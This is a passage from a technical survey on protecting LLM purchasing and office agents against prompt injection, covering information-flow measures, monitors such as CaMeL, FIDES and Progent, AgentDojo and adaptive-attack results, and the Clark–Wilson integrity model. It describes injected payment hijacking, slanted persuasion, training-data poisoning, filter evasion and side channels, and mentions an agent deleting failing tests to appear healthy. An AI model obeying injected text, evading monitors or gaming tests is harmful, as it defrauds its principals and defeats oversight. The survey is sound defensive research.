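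In the laptop purchase, contamination is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because the output is a choice among three suppliers. This limit holds however long or persuasive the brochures are. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so copying a harmless 3,000-character brochure into a summary could add about 3,000 bits. A 100-bit limit on contamination would therefore block the summary but still let B take the whole order.

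A common argument for endorsement is that an attacker can pass only a few bits through the endorsed value. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts an email into one of n categories and endorses the category, since an attacker can pass at most log₂ n bits this way. That is reasonable if the category only sets the subject line of a reply. But the number of bits limits only how many outcomes the attacker can choose between, not how harmful they are, and one of them may cost millions.

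Suppression comes closer to measuring harm, because it compares the output with the right answer. If suppliers A, B and C are equally likely to be the best, and B's wording makes the agent choose B every time, you learn nothing from its choice about which supplier is best. Suppression is then the full 1.58 bits needed to identify the best supplier. Errors made without an attacker also cause suppression. An agent that errs one time in ten, choosing each of the two wrong suppliers equally often, suppresses about 0.57 bits.

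Clarkson and Schneider offer a way to separate these causes for communication channels. They define the attacker's share as the difference between the most and the least suppression that the attacker can cause by changing the untrusted input. In the purchase example, this share is 1.58 bits for wording that always gets B the order, if the agent would otherwise choose correctly, and zero for arithmetic slips that happen equally often whatever the brochures contain. In their own examples of faulty programs, a loop that omits one number from a sum by mistake suppresses 1 bit, and a loop that adds an extra number chosen by an attacker suppresses about 0.93 bits. The totals are nearly the same, but only the second program lets an attacker influence the output.

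Clarkson and Schneider count an output as intact if a knowledgeable user could recover the right answer from it, so suppression doesn't measure money lost. Suppose an agent always pays supplier B when A is best, C when B is best, and A when C is best. Anyone who knew the pattern could work out the best supplier from the payment, so suppression is zero, even though the company has paid the wrong supplier every time.

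The specification must also give one correct output for each trusted input. The company's criteria don't do this when a longer warranty comes with a later delivery date. *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs* (Chothia, Novakovic and Singh) proposes a definition for probabilistic specifications. That would suit a lottery, which is supposed to be random, but not the company's criteria, which are incomplete and have no agreed odds for how to weigh warranty against delivery.

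### Estimating influence inside a language model

These definitions need probabilities over every possible input, which nobody can list for a language model. Štorek and colleagues designed GIF to estimate influence from a single prompt. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF measures how much small changes to the embeddings of one passage would shift the model's probabilities for the next token. It approximates the model near the given prompt as a linear channel with Gaussian noise, for which mutual information has a simple formula:

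I = ½ log det(I_s + τAAᵀ)

The matrix A describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction, τ sets the size of the changes, and I_s is the identity matrix. Štorek and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that, under stated smoothness assumptions, the estimate does not undercount the true flow as the changes become very small.

In one example, a hiring agent reads a CV that contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the injected instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the remaining text. The figures show which passage mattered most, but they measure sensitivity to small changes, so they aren't comparable with the 1.58-bit limit on a choice of supplier.

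Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on six models and three benchmarks covering prompt injection and privacy leaks, and report that it found nearly all the harmful flows. GIF can also pass the most influential passages to a second language model, which judges whether their influence is acceptable. With GIF's help, a small judge, Qwen 3 8B, matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 at less than one-eightieth of the cost. In the tilted comparison, the second model would have to make the hard judgment, because B's real price cut should also influence the choice.

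*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in GIF's kind of measurement. The signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token it writes. If the model is 99% sure of "B", this factor is 0.01, even if B's brochure is the reason for its confidence. In about one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. Another test, deleting a passage to see whether the output changes, fails when the same content appears twice.

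Sightline instead uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it writes a new one. Xu and colleagues prove that in a standard transformer, small changes to a passage can affect later output only through attention to that passage. But models also attend to text they don't use, such as punctuation between sections, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. It counts an input as used if the output copies or transforms it, or if the input determines a decision.

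Xu and colleagues evaluated Sightline on 19,672 pairs of inputs and outputs from 2,103 groups of open-source projects absent from its training data. They tuned it to miss at most 1% of real flows on average. Across four models, it missed about 1% and correctly ruled out 43.9% to 65.6% of the inputs that had no influence. In a test with an agent that tracks labels, Sightline removed about half the unnecessary labels without letting any attack through.

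The 1% figure depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the tuning cases. A supplier who designs a brochure to sway the model while attracting little attention would violate that assumption. B's brochure determined the choice in both the tilted comparison and the honest price cut, so even a perfect version of Sightline would report this in both cases.

### The five purchases

The table compares three tests. The first is noninterference between the brochures and the payment. The second endorses the agent's choice if it is A, B or C. The third is the attacker's share of suppression, adapted to a particular purchase by comparing the suppliers' wording with neutral wording that states the same facts.

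| Case | Noninterference | Endorse A, B or C | Attacker's share of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked payment | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Tilted comparison | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Poisoned model | Pass if the model always picks B, otherwise flag | Pass | Flag only if training text counts as untrusted input |
| Honest mistake | Flag | Pass | Separate |
| Honest price cut | Flag | Pass | Pass if the real price counts as trusted input |

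Noninterference is a property of an agent's behavior across all possible brochures, so it classifies every purchase by the same agent the same way. It therefore can't separate the honest mistake from the tilted comparison, and it wrongly flags the price cut. It is even less useful for the poisoned model. If the poisoning makes the model pick B whatever it reads, the brochures have no influence and the agent satisfies noninterference. Treating the training text as untrusted input would correct this, but then any model that had learned something useful from the web would also violate noninterference.

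The attacker's share of suppression can give the right verdict on all five, but only if the company first decides which inputs to trust and what the correct choice would be. Clarkson and Schneider's specification takes only trusted inputs, so the company has to treat the suppliers' real prices, delivery times and warranties as trusted facts and everything else in the brochures as untrusted wording. It also needs a rule that picks one winner from those facts. For the poisoned model, it would need to know what the model would have chosen without B's planted text in its training data, which generally means training another model.

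## How do agents built on integrity labels and permission checks perform under attack?

Several research groups have built agents that use integrity labels or permission rules. Their designs assume that outsiders will sometimes mislead the model, so ordinary software outside the model decides which actions to allow. Narisetty and colleagues compare this approach with the solution to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the user's text, after filters for malicious text had failed to solve it.

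Security engineers call the software that decides whether an action is allowed a reference monitor, a concept that James Anderson described in 1972. A reference monitor must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. In an agent, the model proposes a tool call, the monitor checks the call against its rules, and the tool runs only if the rules allow it. A brochure may change what the model proposes, but the monitor still applies the same rules.

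### How the designs work

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the principal's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model processes the untrusted content and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model refers to them by name, for example to send "summary 1" to a manager. Text planted in an email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a tool call. CaMeL and FIDES both implement this pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the pattern keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

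CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds labels to the pattern. The privileged model writes the program that CaMeL's interpreter runs, and every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against that tool's policy, which might require a payee to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that such policies can express more than a simple comparison of labels can. The agent's security then depends on every tool's policy being correct.

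*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner react to what it finds along the way. FIDES attaches a label to every message, tool argument and tool result. Each label records whether the data are trusted and who may read them. As in LLMbda, one untrusted message makes the whole conversation untrusted, so FIDES hides any result that would change the conversation's label and gives the planner a variable name instead. The planner can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The answer's label records this restriction, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted prose. The monitor checks the labels just before each tool call.

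Progent puts no labels on data. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write rules about tool names and arguments, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the principal's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and may propose changes as the task unfolds. A solver, which settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old rules P with the new rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

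A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. The language model can therefore tighten the rules unaided, but can't loosen them.

Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, fixes a complete plan before any tool runs, and its planner never receives tool results. A plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something to the user, branch, or loop. Each value has separate confidentiality and integrity labels, and a computed value takes the join of its inputs' labels. Steps inside a branch also take the label of the branch condition, which covers implicit flows. A verifier propagates these labels through the whole plan and rejects it if any step would send untrusted data to a tool that requires trusted input.

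A programming language's type checker can perform similar checks. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, have the agent write its actions as Haskell programs and run only those that pass the type check. For example, an agent compiling a bibliography can write an entry to a file only if the entry has the type "trusted", and only a function that fetches entries from a reputable database can produce entries of that type. They report that their agent completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

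### Following the hijacked payment

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on FIDES, and one of the three brochures contains an instruction to send the deposit to a thief's account.

1. The company's request enters the conversation with a trusted label.
2. The planner calls a tool to fetch the brochures. Their text is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
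3. The planner asks the quarantined model which supplier is best, and restricts the answer to A, B or C. The quarantined model reads the planted instruction, but it has no payment tool and can't answer with an account number.
4. The planner reads the answer. The conversation's label now records an untrusted choice among three options.
5. The planner looks up the chosen supplier's account in the company's own records and proposes the payment. The monitor allows it if the company's policy accepts a three-way choice from an untrusted source.

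The thief gets nothing, although the planted text could still affect which supplier wins. If the planner had opened a brochure in full, the conversation would have become untrusted and the monitor would have refused the payment, as under Biba's low-water-mark rule.

An attacker can steal money without giving the agent an instruction. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains the attacker's account number. Separating the planner from the invoice doesn't prevent the theft, because even a correct plan would pay whatever account the invoice names. SPA stores the account number with its untrusted label, restores the label when Tuesday's plan retrieves the number, and rejects the plan if the payment tool requires a trusted account.

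### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking settings. A test pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a particular account, and hides text promoting that goal in something the agent will read. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The standard attacks are fixed texts that don't adapt to the defence.

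| Test | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | None with the defence, within its threat model | 84% and 77% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | 75.0% and 59.0% (workspace), 98.8% and 52.5% (banking) |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, 2026 reproduction | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1% |
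| SPA | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.4% and 0.0% | 53.0% and 29.0% |

Narisetty and colleagues give the figures for CaMeL and ran the reproduction. Those two rows count tasks completed under attack, while the task figures for FIDES and SPA come from runs without attacks. The rows also use different models and scoring choices, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

FIDES's count of zero successful attacks depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targets it. This fairly tests whether labels spread correctly and whether the monitor acts on them, but it doesn't cover attacks that arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. The researchers also reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo's software had counted as successful and excluded some, including ones that altered text without changing what the agent did.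 With its policy checks switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so hiding untrusted text removed most of the danger and the checks removed the rest.

Shi and colleagues measured Progent's 1.0% attack success rate in a setting that approved every proposed expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules, without updates, had already reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this person had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious payee. They also tested three attacks designed to trick the rule-writing model, which raised attack success only marginally.

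Nearly all of SPA's protection came from planning before reading. Without label checks, four of 949 attacks succeeded, all against the same banking task. The checks stopped those four but also many legitimate tasks. The verifier ended about 53% of runs by rejecting the plan, usually because a tool's untrusted output would have become an argument to a more sensitive tool. A company that expected only attacks like these could reasonably decide not to give up almost half the completed work to stop the last 0.4% of them.

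Narisetty and colleagues reproduced the Progent result on a much weaker agent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They tested eight user tasks from each of three settings, left out travel because the model got stuck in long loops, and repeated everything three times. Progent cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a routine, pre-authorised step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. This attack succeeded less often, at 2.6%.

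That last figure is weak evidence of how well Progent resists a capable attacker. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey it. In the workspace setting, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the small model answered the user's question and ignored the planted instruction. The defence's drawbacks were clearer. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

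### Stronger attacks and a different kind of agent

An attack may fail simply because it is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, used an automated attacker that learns from its successes. Against most of the defended models, the attacker had no successes to learn from, so it never improved. The paper therefore does not count these failed runs as evidence that its models resist adaptive attacks.

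*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a more serious test because its attacks adapt. A strong language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes an injection, receives its success rate against the defended agent, identifies possible reasons for failure and tries again, for six rounds. It has no access to the agent's internals and isn't told which defence is running. On GPT-4o-mini, this attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time against Progent. PIGuard, a filter designed to detect injected text, blocked every fixed attack on the same model but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

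Ma and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how much each request left to outside content. Some requests specify the action and all its details. Others specify the action but leave a detail, such as the amount of a bill, to a file. The most open ones ask the agent to do whatever a web page or to-do list says. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the most open ones. Progent kept attack success at 11% or below in all three groups. On many open tasks it did so by permitting only read-only tools, so the agent couldn't have carried out the to-do list either.

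These results support the idea that fixed rules are harder to beat than a filter. But the attacker had only six rounds, and one with more time or with access to the model's weights might do better.

The rules also need something definite to check. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do all their work by typing commands into a terminal. It adapted Progent's rules to these commands and added a simplified check based on CaMeL's central principle. Neither clearly reduced attack success on any of five models. With Progent's rules, attack success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 54.0% to 17.0%. By contrast, Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection, cut attack success on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 29.6% to 7.8%.

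Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, and the full CaMeL might have done better. A likely reason for the poor result is that a terminal command can do almost anything and the same action can be written in many ways, whereas a payment tool has a field for the payee. Many coding agents work through a terminal, so AgentDojo's results may not carry over to them.

### What a working monitor leaves open

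Even a monitor that never makes a mistake relies on labels or rules that someone else supplied. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES, as released, treats unlabeled data as trusted. In one of Costa and colleagues' test runs, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent never read the transaction's description, which FIDES had hidden, but it decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. The monitor allowed this because amounts were labeled as trusted. But the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger might be able to trigger the change.

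Progent depends on its rules in a similar way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that handwritten policies are prone to error and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax them. The solver described by Shi and colleagues prevents policies from being relaxed silently, but someone still has to judge whether each relaxation is justified.

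A harder problem is that many ordinary tasks require untrusted text to cause an action. For example, a user may ask an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of them by design. FIDES can handle the meeting by asking a quarantined model for a yes or no, then passing the date and guests to the calendar tool without showing them to the planner. The sender can then cause only one calendar entry, but still decides what it contains. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which such tasks an agent can do securely.

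CaMeL asks the user to approve the action. People who see many such requests may stop reading them, and an attacker can write text that makes a bad action look routine. Progent reduces this burden, since only 6% of its rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. That figure doesn't show how carefully a tired employee would review those changes, and Progent's perfect score with human review depends on the assumption that the reviewer is an expert.

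Side channels let information escape without passing through a value that the monitor checks. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two against its own system, one using indirect dependencies between values and the other using errors that an attacker triggers. FIDES guarantees only that private data won't flow directly to an outsider, so someone who can watch its sequence of tool calls may still infer something about that data. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference, the stronger guarantee, too restrictive to enforce. SPA labels branches, which covers more of these flows but gives its verifier more reasons to reject a legitimate plan.

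In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) found a related limit in FlowSeal, which protects private records by inspecting everything an agent writes or shares. FlowSeal cut leaks from 52.2% to 0.5% against an attack that disguised a request for private information as work on a shared document. But labels can't show whether a paraphrase reveals a record, so FlowSeal uses a separate language model to compare the two. This comparison always runs, but its result is still a model's judgement.

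Finally, a monitor on tool calls does not prevent harm caused by text alone. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email could tell the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the agent would send it without breaking any rule. A false summary would also pass. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such text-only attacks from what the system tries to prevent, and Shi and colleagues do the same for Progent. SPA can check text before displaying it to the user, and it replaces anything that breaks its display policy with a marker. If that policy required trusted text, however, the company would never see a comparison based on suppliers' brochures, even if the brochures were honest.

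### What the tilted comparison looks like to a monitor

Under Progent, the company's request would probably produce a rule allowing a deposit to A, B or C, and the payment to B in the tilted comparison satisfies that rule. FIDES also allows the payment if the company's policy accepts an untrusted choice among the three. If the policy doesn't, the monitor blocks the payment, but it also blocks the purchase prompted by the honest price cut and every correct purchase from A.

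SPA would accept or reject the plan before the agent fetched any brochures, so its decision can't depend on what B wrote. The plan makes the payment depend on the brochures, so the verifier rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input and accepts it if the company has relaxed that requirement.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that Progent can't prevent preference manipulation, in which an attacker gets an agent to favour the attacker's product among valid options. AgentDojo contains two such attacks, which steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel. The researchers removed both from all their experiments, arguing that someone who controls the source of the information could change it and that even a human couldn't tell the difference.

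Shi and colleagues' argument is reasonable for a hotel that lies about its prices, since no reader of the listing could detect the lie. It fits the tilted comparison less well, because B hasn't falsified anything and a careful buyer with the same three brochures could see that A is cheaper or delivers sooner. B may also prefer slanted wording to a false price, because a false price could expose it to a fraud claim. But they are right that a list of permitted tool calls wouldn't reveal the problem. The monitor's log would show three pages read and one approved supplier paid, just as it would if B had deserved the order.

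## What does the Clark–Wilson model add, and how far does it carry over to agents?

The monitors in FIDES and Progent control which actions an agent may take. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model focuses instead on the records that actions change, and sets rules to keep those records valid. *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, describes the model as an abstraction of the double-entry bookkeeping that banks and accountants already used.

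Clark and Wilson took two practices from accounting. The first, the well-formed transaction, lets people change data only in set ways that keep the records consistent. A bookkeeper, for example, enters each sum twice, writes in ink, and corrects mistakes by adding a new entry instead of erasing the old one. The second, separation of duty, keeps any one person from completing a fraud.

### The nine rules

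Constrained data items are the records whose integrity a company wants to protect, such as its payment ledger and its file of approved suppliers. Unconstrained data items are all other data, including whatever a clerk types and, for the purchasing agent, the three brochures. A transformation procedure is a program that changes constrained data. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained data are in a valid state, as an auditor does by balancing the books. The company's integrity policy defines what counts as valid.

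Rules C1 to C5 concern certification, in which a person outside the running system judges whether a procedure does what the policy requires. The computer enforces rules E1 to E4.

| Rule | Requirement | Example from the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures correctly establish that all constrained data are valid at the time they run | The monthly reconciliation detects a ledger that doesn't balance |
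| C2 | Each transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data, and the certifier lists the data it may work on | The payment program debits one account and credits another by the same sum |
| C3 | The permissions in rule E2 provide separation of duty | Whoever adds suppliers to the file can't also approve payments |
| C4 | Each transformation procedure writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did | The log holds the request, the approval and the payment |
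| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained data makes a valid change or no change, for every possible value of that data | An order form accepts a plausible price and rejects anything else |
| E1 | Only certified procedures change constrained data, and each changes only the data listed for it | Nobody can open the ledger in a text editor and alter it |
| E2 | Each user runs only the procedures, on the data, that the system lists for that user | A buyer can pay laptop deposits but not salaries |
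| E3 | The system authenticates every user who runs a procedure | The buyer logs in before paying |
| E4 | Only a certifier may change these lists, and certifiers may not run what they certify | The person who certifies the payment program can't make payments with it |

Clark and Wilson used these rules to argue by induction that the constrained data stay valid. Let V(S) mean that the constrained data are valid in state S.

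1. A verification procedure runs and finds the data valid, so V(S₀) holds.
2. Only transformation procedures change the data, so each later state is Sₙ₊₁ = Tₙ(Sₙ) for some procedure Tₙ.
3. **Premise:** people have certified every procedure, and they were right, so V(S) implies V(Tₙ(S)).
4. Therefore V(Sₙ) holds for every n.

The computer can guarantee the second step by enforcing E1, but it can't guarantee the third. If a certifier wrongly approves a procedure, the proof no longer covers anything that happens after that procedure runs. The proof also holds only if procedures run one at a time, or produce the same result as if they did.

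### The objection to Biba

Biba's model could represent part of this scheme, with constrained data at a high integrity level and unconstrained data at a low one. Clark and Wilson objected that it had no ordinary way to move data from low to high. Accepting input is the most common thing a business computer does, but Biba's model left it to trusted processes outside its rules. Rule C5 brings this step inside the model by requiring procedures that check input to be certified like any other.

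Clark and Wilson also thought integrity levels were unsuited to business data. Under Biba's rules, a high-integrity clerk may write anything to a high-integrity ledger, including a debit with no matching credit. Clark and Wilson instead attached to each record a list of the programs that may change it, and gave users permission to run particular programs on particular data.

Biba's low-water-mark policy stopped the purchasing agent from paying anyone once it had opened a brochure. Clark and Wilson's rules let a brochure affect a payment as long as a certified procedure handles the brochure's text, so the company has to decide what that procedure is.

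### The language model as a transformation procedure

One option is to treat the language model and its tools together as a transformation procedure. It takes the brochures as unconstrained input and changes the ledger by making a payment. The computer can enforce all the E rules on this procedure, since the company can give the agent its own account, list the data it may access and stop it from editing the list.

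Certification is much harder. Let T(S, u) be the state that results when the procedure runs on data S with untrusted input u. Rule C5 requires

V(T(S, u)) or T(S, u) = S, for every valid S and every possible u

Programmers can meet this requirement for an ordinary input form by reasoning about its code. If the code rejects everything except a whole number between 1 and 10,000, a certifier knows without testing that it will reject any page of persuasive prose. A language model has no equivalent line of code to inspect. A 3,000-character brochure written with a set of 100 characters has 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so nobody can test them all.

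Random testing gives little assurance, because an attacker chooses the input. If 10,000 random brochures caused no bad payment, a tester could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would cause one, but an attacker needs only one that works. A single successful injection disproves the certificate, and AutoDojo's attacks produced many against an undefended model. Nobody has shown that a model meets C5, even setting aside whether a certifier could vouch for how developers trained it.

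If a company settles for a procedure that almost always makes valid changes, the inductive argument gets weaker with every purchase. If each purchase has an independent 0.1% chance of leaving the ledger invalid, the chance that 1,000 purchases all leave it valid is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Regular audits would help, but only with errors they can detect.

### The language model as a source of unconstrained data

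The company could instead treat everything the model writes as unconstrained data, like a form that a stranger has filled in. The model proposes a payment, and a conventional program decides whether to make it. This program is now the transformation procedure, so C5 applies to code that a person can read. It might accept a proposal only if

- the payee is A, B or C
- the account number matches the approved supplier file
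- the amount equals the deposit due on the supplier's price
- the company hasn't already paid this deposit.

The induction now works. The ledger stays valid even if an attacker hijacks the model or has poisoned its training, because the proof requires no assumptions about the model.

However, the proof guarantees only what the company includes in its definition of "valid". Let A(S) be the set of payments that the program accepts in state S. Someone who controls the model can cause any payment in A(S) and none outside it. With the four checks above, A(S) contains one payment to each supplier, so B can still win the order with slanted wording.

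More checks would make the set smaller. If the program worked out the best supplier from price, delivery time and warranty, and accepted only a payment to that supplier, B's wording could not affect who gets the money. But the company would then not need the model to choose a supplier. The model would be useful mainly for extracting the figures from the brochures.

Those figures need protection too. If the agent copies prices into its proposal and the program relies on the copies, a hijacked agent can write false prices. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) warns that an agent that falsifies the context it sends will get a deterministic but false verdict. It proposes having another component attest to the decisive facts, or having the component that makes the decision collect them itself. Here, the payment program could fetch each price from the supplier's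 price page.

### Two systems with a similar design

Two systems from 2026 also treat a model's output as a proposal that conventional software must check. Neither paper cites Clark and Wilson, so the resemblance seems to come from working on a similar problem. One draws mainly on information-flow control and capabilities (unforgeable permissions for particular actions), and the other draws on database transactions.

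*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a gate that checks each action just before it takes effect. An agent may read and quote text that an attacker could have written, but that text can't determine a protected part of an action unless trusted code first checks one narrow value and releases it for one named field. For example, the path of a file that needs repair may come from an error log, but the log can't determine which tool the agent uses, and the word "approved" in it doesn't count as approval.

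The gate also checks the exact effect of code-like content, such as a software patch, and whether the action is allowed at all. All these permissions must refer to the same recorded action. If anyone alters the action after the checks, it no longer matches the record and the gate blocks it.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI in 720 AgentDojo episodes and 400 episodes in which agents worked on code repositories, and observed no unauthorised action getting past the gate, although the models proposed some. In a separate test of what models propose under attack, 196 of 300 proposals contained an unauthorised value, and none of these took effect.

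In the repository tests, agents safely completed 231 of the 400 tasks. In 73 of the others, the system couldn't parse the model's output, and in 61 the proposed change never received authorisation. In the remaining 35, the change had full authorisation but the agent still failed the task. The AgentDojo runs produced 199 safe completions, but these span six defence conditions, so they don't give a completion rate for CXI alone.

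These results depend on policies that people wrote and checked by hand, much as certifiers do in Clark and Wilson's model. The policies covered 149 fields across 24 kinds of endpoint, such as file writes and database operations. An audit found 18 problems, nine of high severity. In some places, for example, ordinary prose had counted as approval. Santos-Grueiro resolved the problems that would have blocked use, but cautions that independently written policies would need their own review.

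*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) applies a similar principle to workflows that language models generate. In the paper's example, a model reschedules a family's Thanksgiving after the father's flight is delayed. The new plan looks well formed, but it assumes off-peak driving times during rush hour and leaves out the trip to pick up the grandmother. Mnemosyne checks each proposed change against declared rules and the plan's current state. It adds accepted changes to an append-only log and rejects the rest, giving a reason for each.

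Chang and Geng's main safety proof closely parallels Clark and Wilson's 1987 argument. The log starts empty or with trusted entries, and only the gate can add to it. Since the gate adds only changes that satisfy the rules, every entry satisfies them, by induction on the length of the log. The proof holds even if the model is incompetent or dishonest. It assumes no other route to the log exists, which Chang and Geng tested but did not formally prove for their Python code.

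In one experiment, six kinds of simulated proposer, including a random one and an adversarial one, made 60 proposals. A system that accepted everything recorded 37 invalid changes, while Mnemosyne accepted only the 23 valid ones. Four real language models then made 80 proposals, and Mnemosyne again accepted no invalid changes. It rejected 16 of the 40 proposals that these models made partway through a task. In a separate test, the checks reduced throughput by 5.2% to 6.6%.

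Mnemosyne also has a rule with no direct counterpart among Clark and Wilson's nine. A coding agent could make a broken program look healthy by deleting the test that fails. Mnemosyne rejects any repair that removes the evidence of a fault, unless the fault is fixed according to its rules. In an experiment, it blocked all 20 such repairs and still accepted the eight valid ones.

Neither system prevents a bad choice among permitted actions. Santos-Grueiro treats the quality of the agent's work as a separate concern. Chang and Geng prove that learned components can't cause an invalid change, but acknowledge that these components may lead to "selection among admissible but suboptimal proposals". The tilted comparison fits that description well, since B is an approved supplier but not the best one.

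### Matching the records to the world

Records can satisfy every rule and still be false, in which case they lack external consistency. Clark and Wilson pointed out that computers can't normally check external consistency directly, because they have no sensors to observe what the records describe. The Clark–Wilson model relies on separation of duty instead.

Clark and Wilson's example was a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who controlled all four could order goods from a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery that never arrived and send the money, and the books would still balance. If a different person handled each step, the person recording the delivery would also have to lie for the fraud to work.

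The method fails if these people collude, and auditors traditionally state that they assume no collusion. Clark and Wilson still considered the method very effective against fraud in practice. They suggested choosing the people for each job at random, so that a dishonest employee couldn't count on working with an accomplice.

In the laptop purchase, separation of duty would catch a payment to a fictitious supplier, but dividing only these four steps would not catch the tilted comparison. B exists, delivers the right number of laptops and sends an accurate invoice, so each person would find that the records match the facts. None of them is responsible for checking whether A would have been better. Chang and Geng set external consistency aside and guarantee only that the log is consistent with the observations Mnemosyne has accepted.

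Several recent designs divide duties among agents, programs and people. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) uses a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an independent auditor, and keeps the gate's rules and the audit record where the agent can't alter them. In the AAM/5C model, an attacker would have to compromise two people's identities to change the rules used to judge an agent, which is a safeguard similar to rule E4.

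The system must also carry out the same action that a person approved. *Provable Authority* (2026) names well-formed transactions and separation of duties as classical integrity requirements. It notes that European payment rules tie an authentication code to a specific amount and payee, and it extends this to every important detail of a transaction. But an accurate record of an approval doesn't ensure that the approval was wise, because a human can approve a misleading request, as *CONTINUITY* (2026) acknowledges about its own system of agent controls.

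### Copies of one model as separate parties

Having a second language model do the approving would be cheaper. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for self-extending agents in which one model proposes a risky action and another judges it. The judge has no tools, so an attacker who takes over only the judge can't act through it.

Suppose the company runs two copies of the same model, one to propose payments and one to approve them. If each has its own account, the computer can authenticate them as two users and enforce E2 and E3. The person who certifies the permissions under C3 must decide whether the two copies count as separate parties.

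Dividing authority between the copies can help. If an injected instruction takes over the copy that reads the brochures, that copy can't pay anyone without the other's approval. The approving copy is safest if it sees only the company's request and the proposed payment, because the brochures' text then can't reach it directly. But then it can't judge whether B is the best supplier. If it does read the brochures, the wording that swayed the first copy is likely to sway it too.

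Clark and Wilson's argument depends on collusion being difficult. Two employees have to agree to commit a fraud, and either might refuse or report the other. Two copies of a model can make the same bad choice without any agreement. If planted training text has made the model favour B, both copies start with that preference, and choosing copies at random wouldn't help. A model from another developer would be a better second party, although different models can share errors too. The certifier should therefore accept copies as a way to separate permissions, but not as independent judges of the same brochures.

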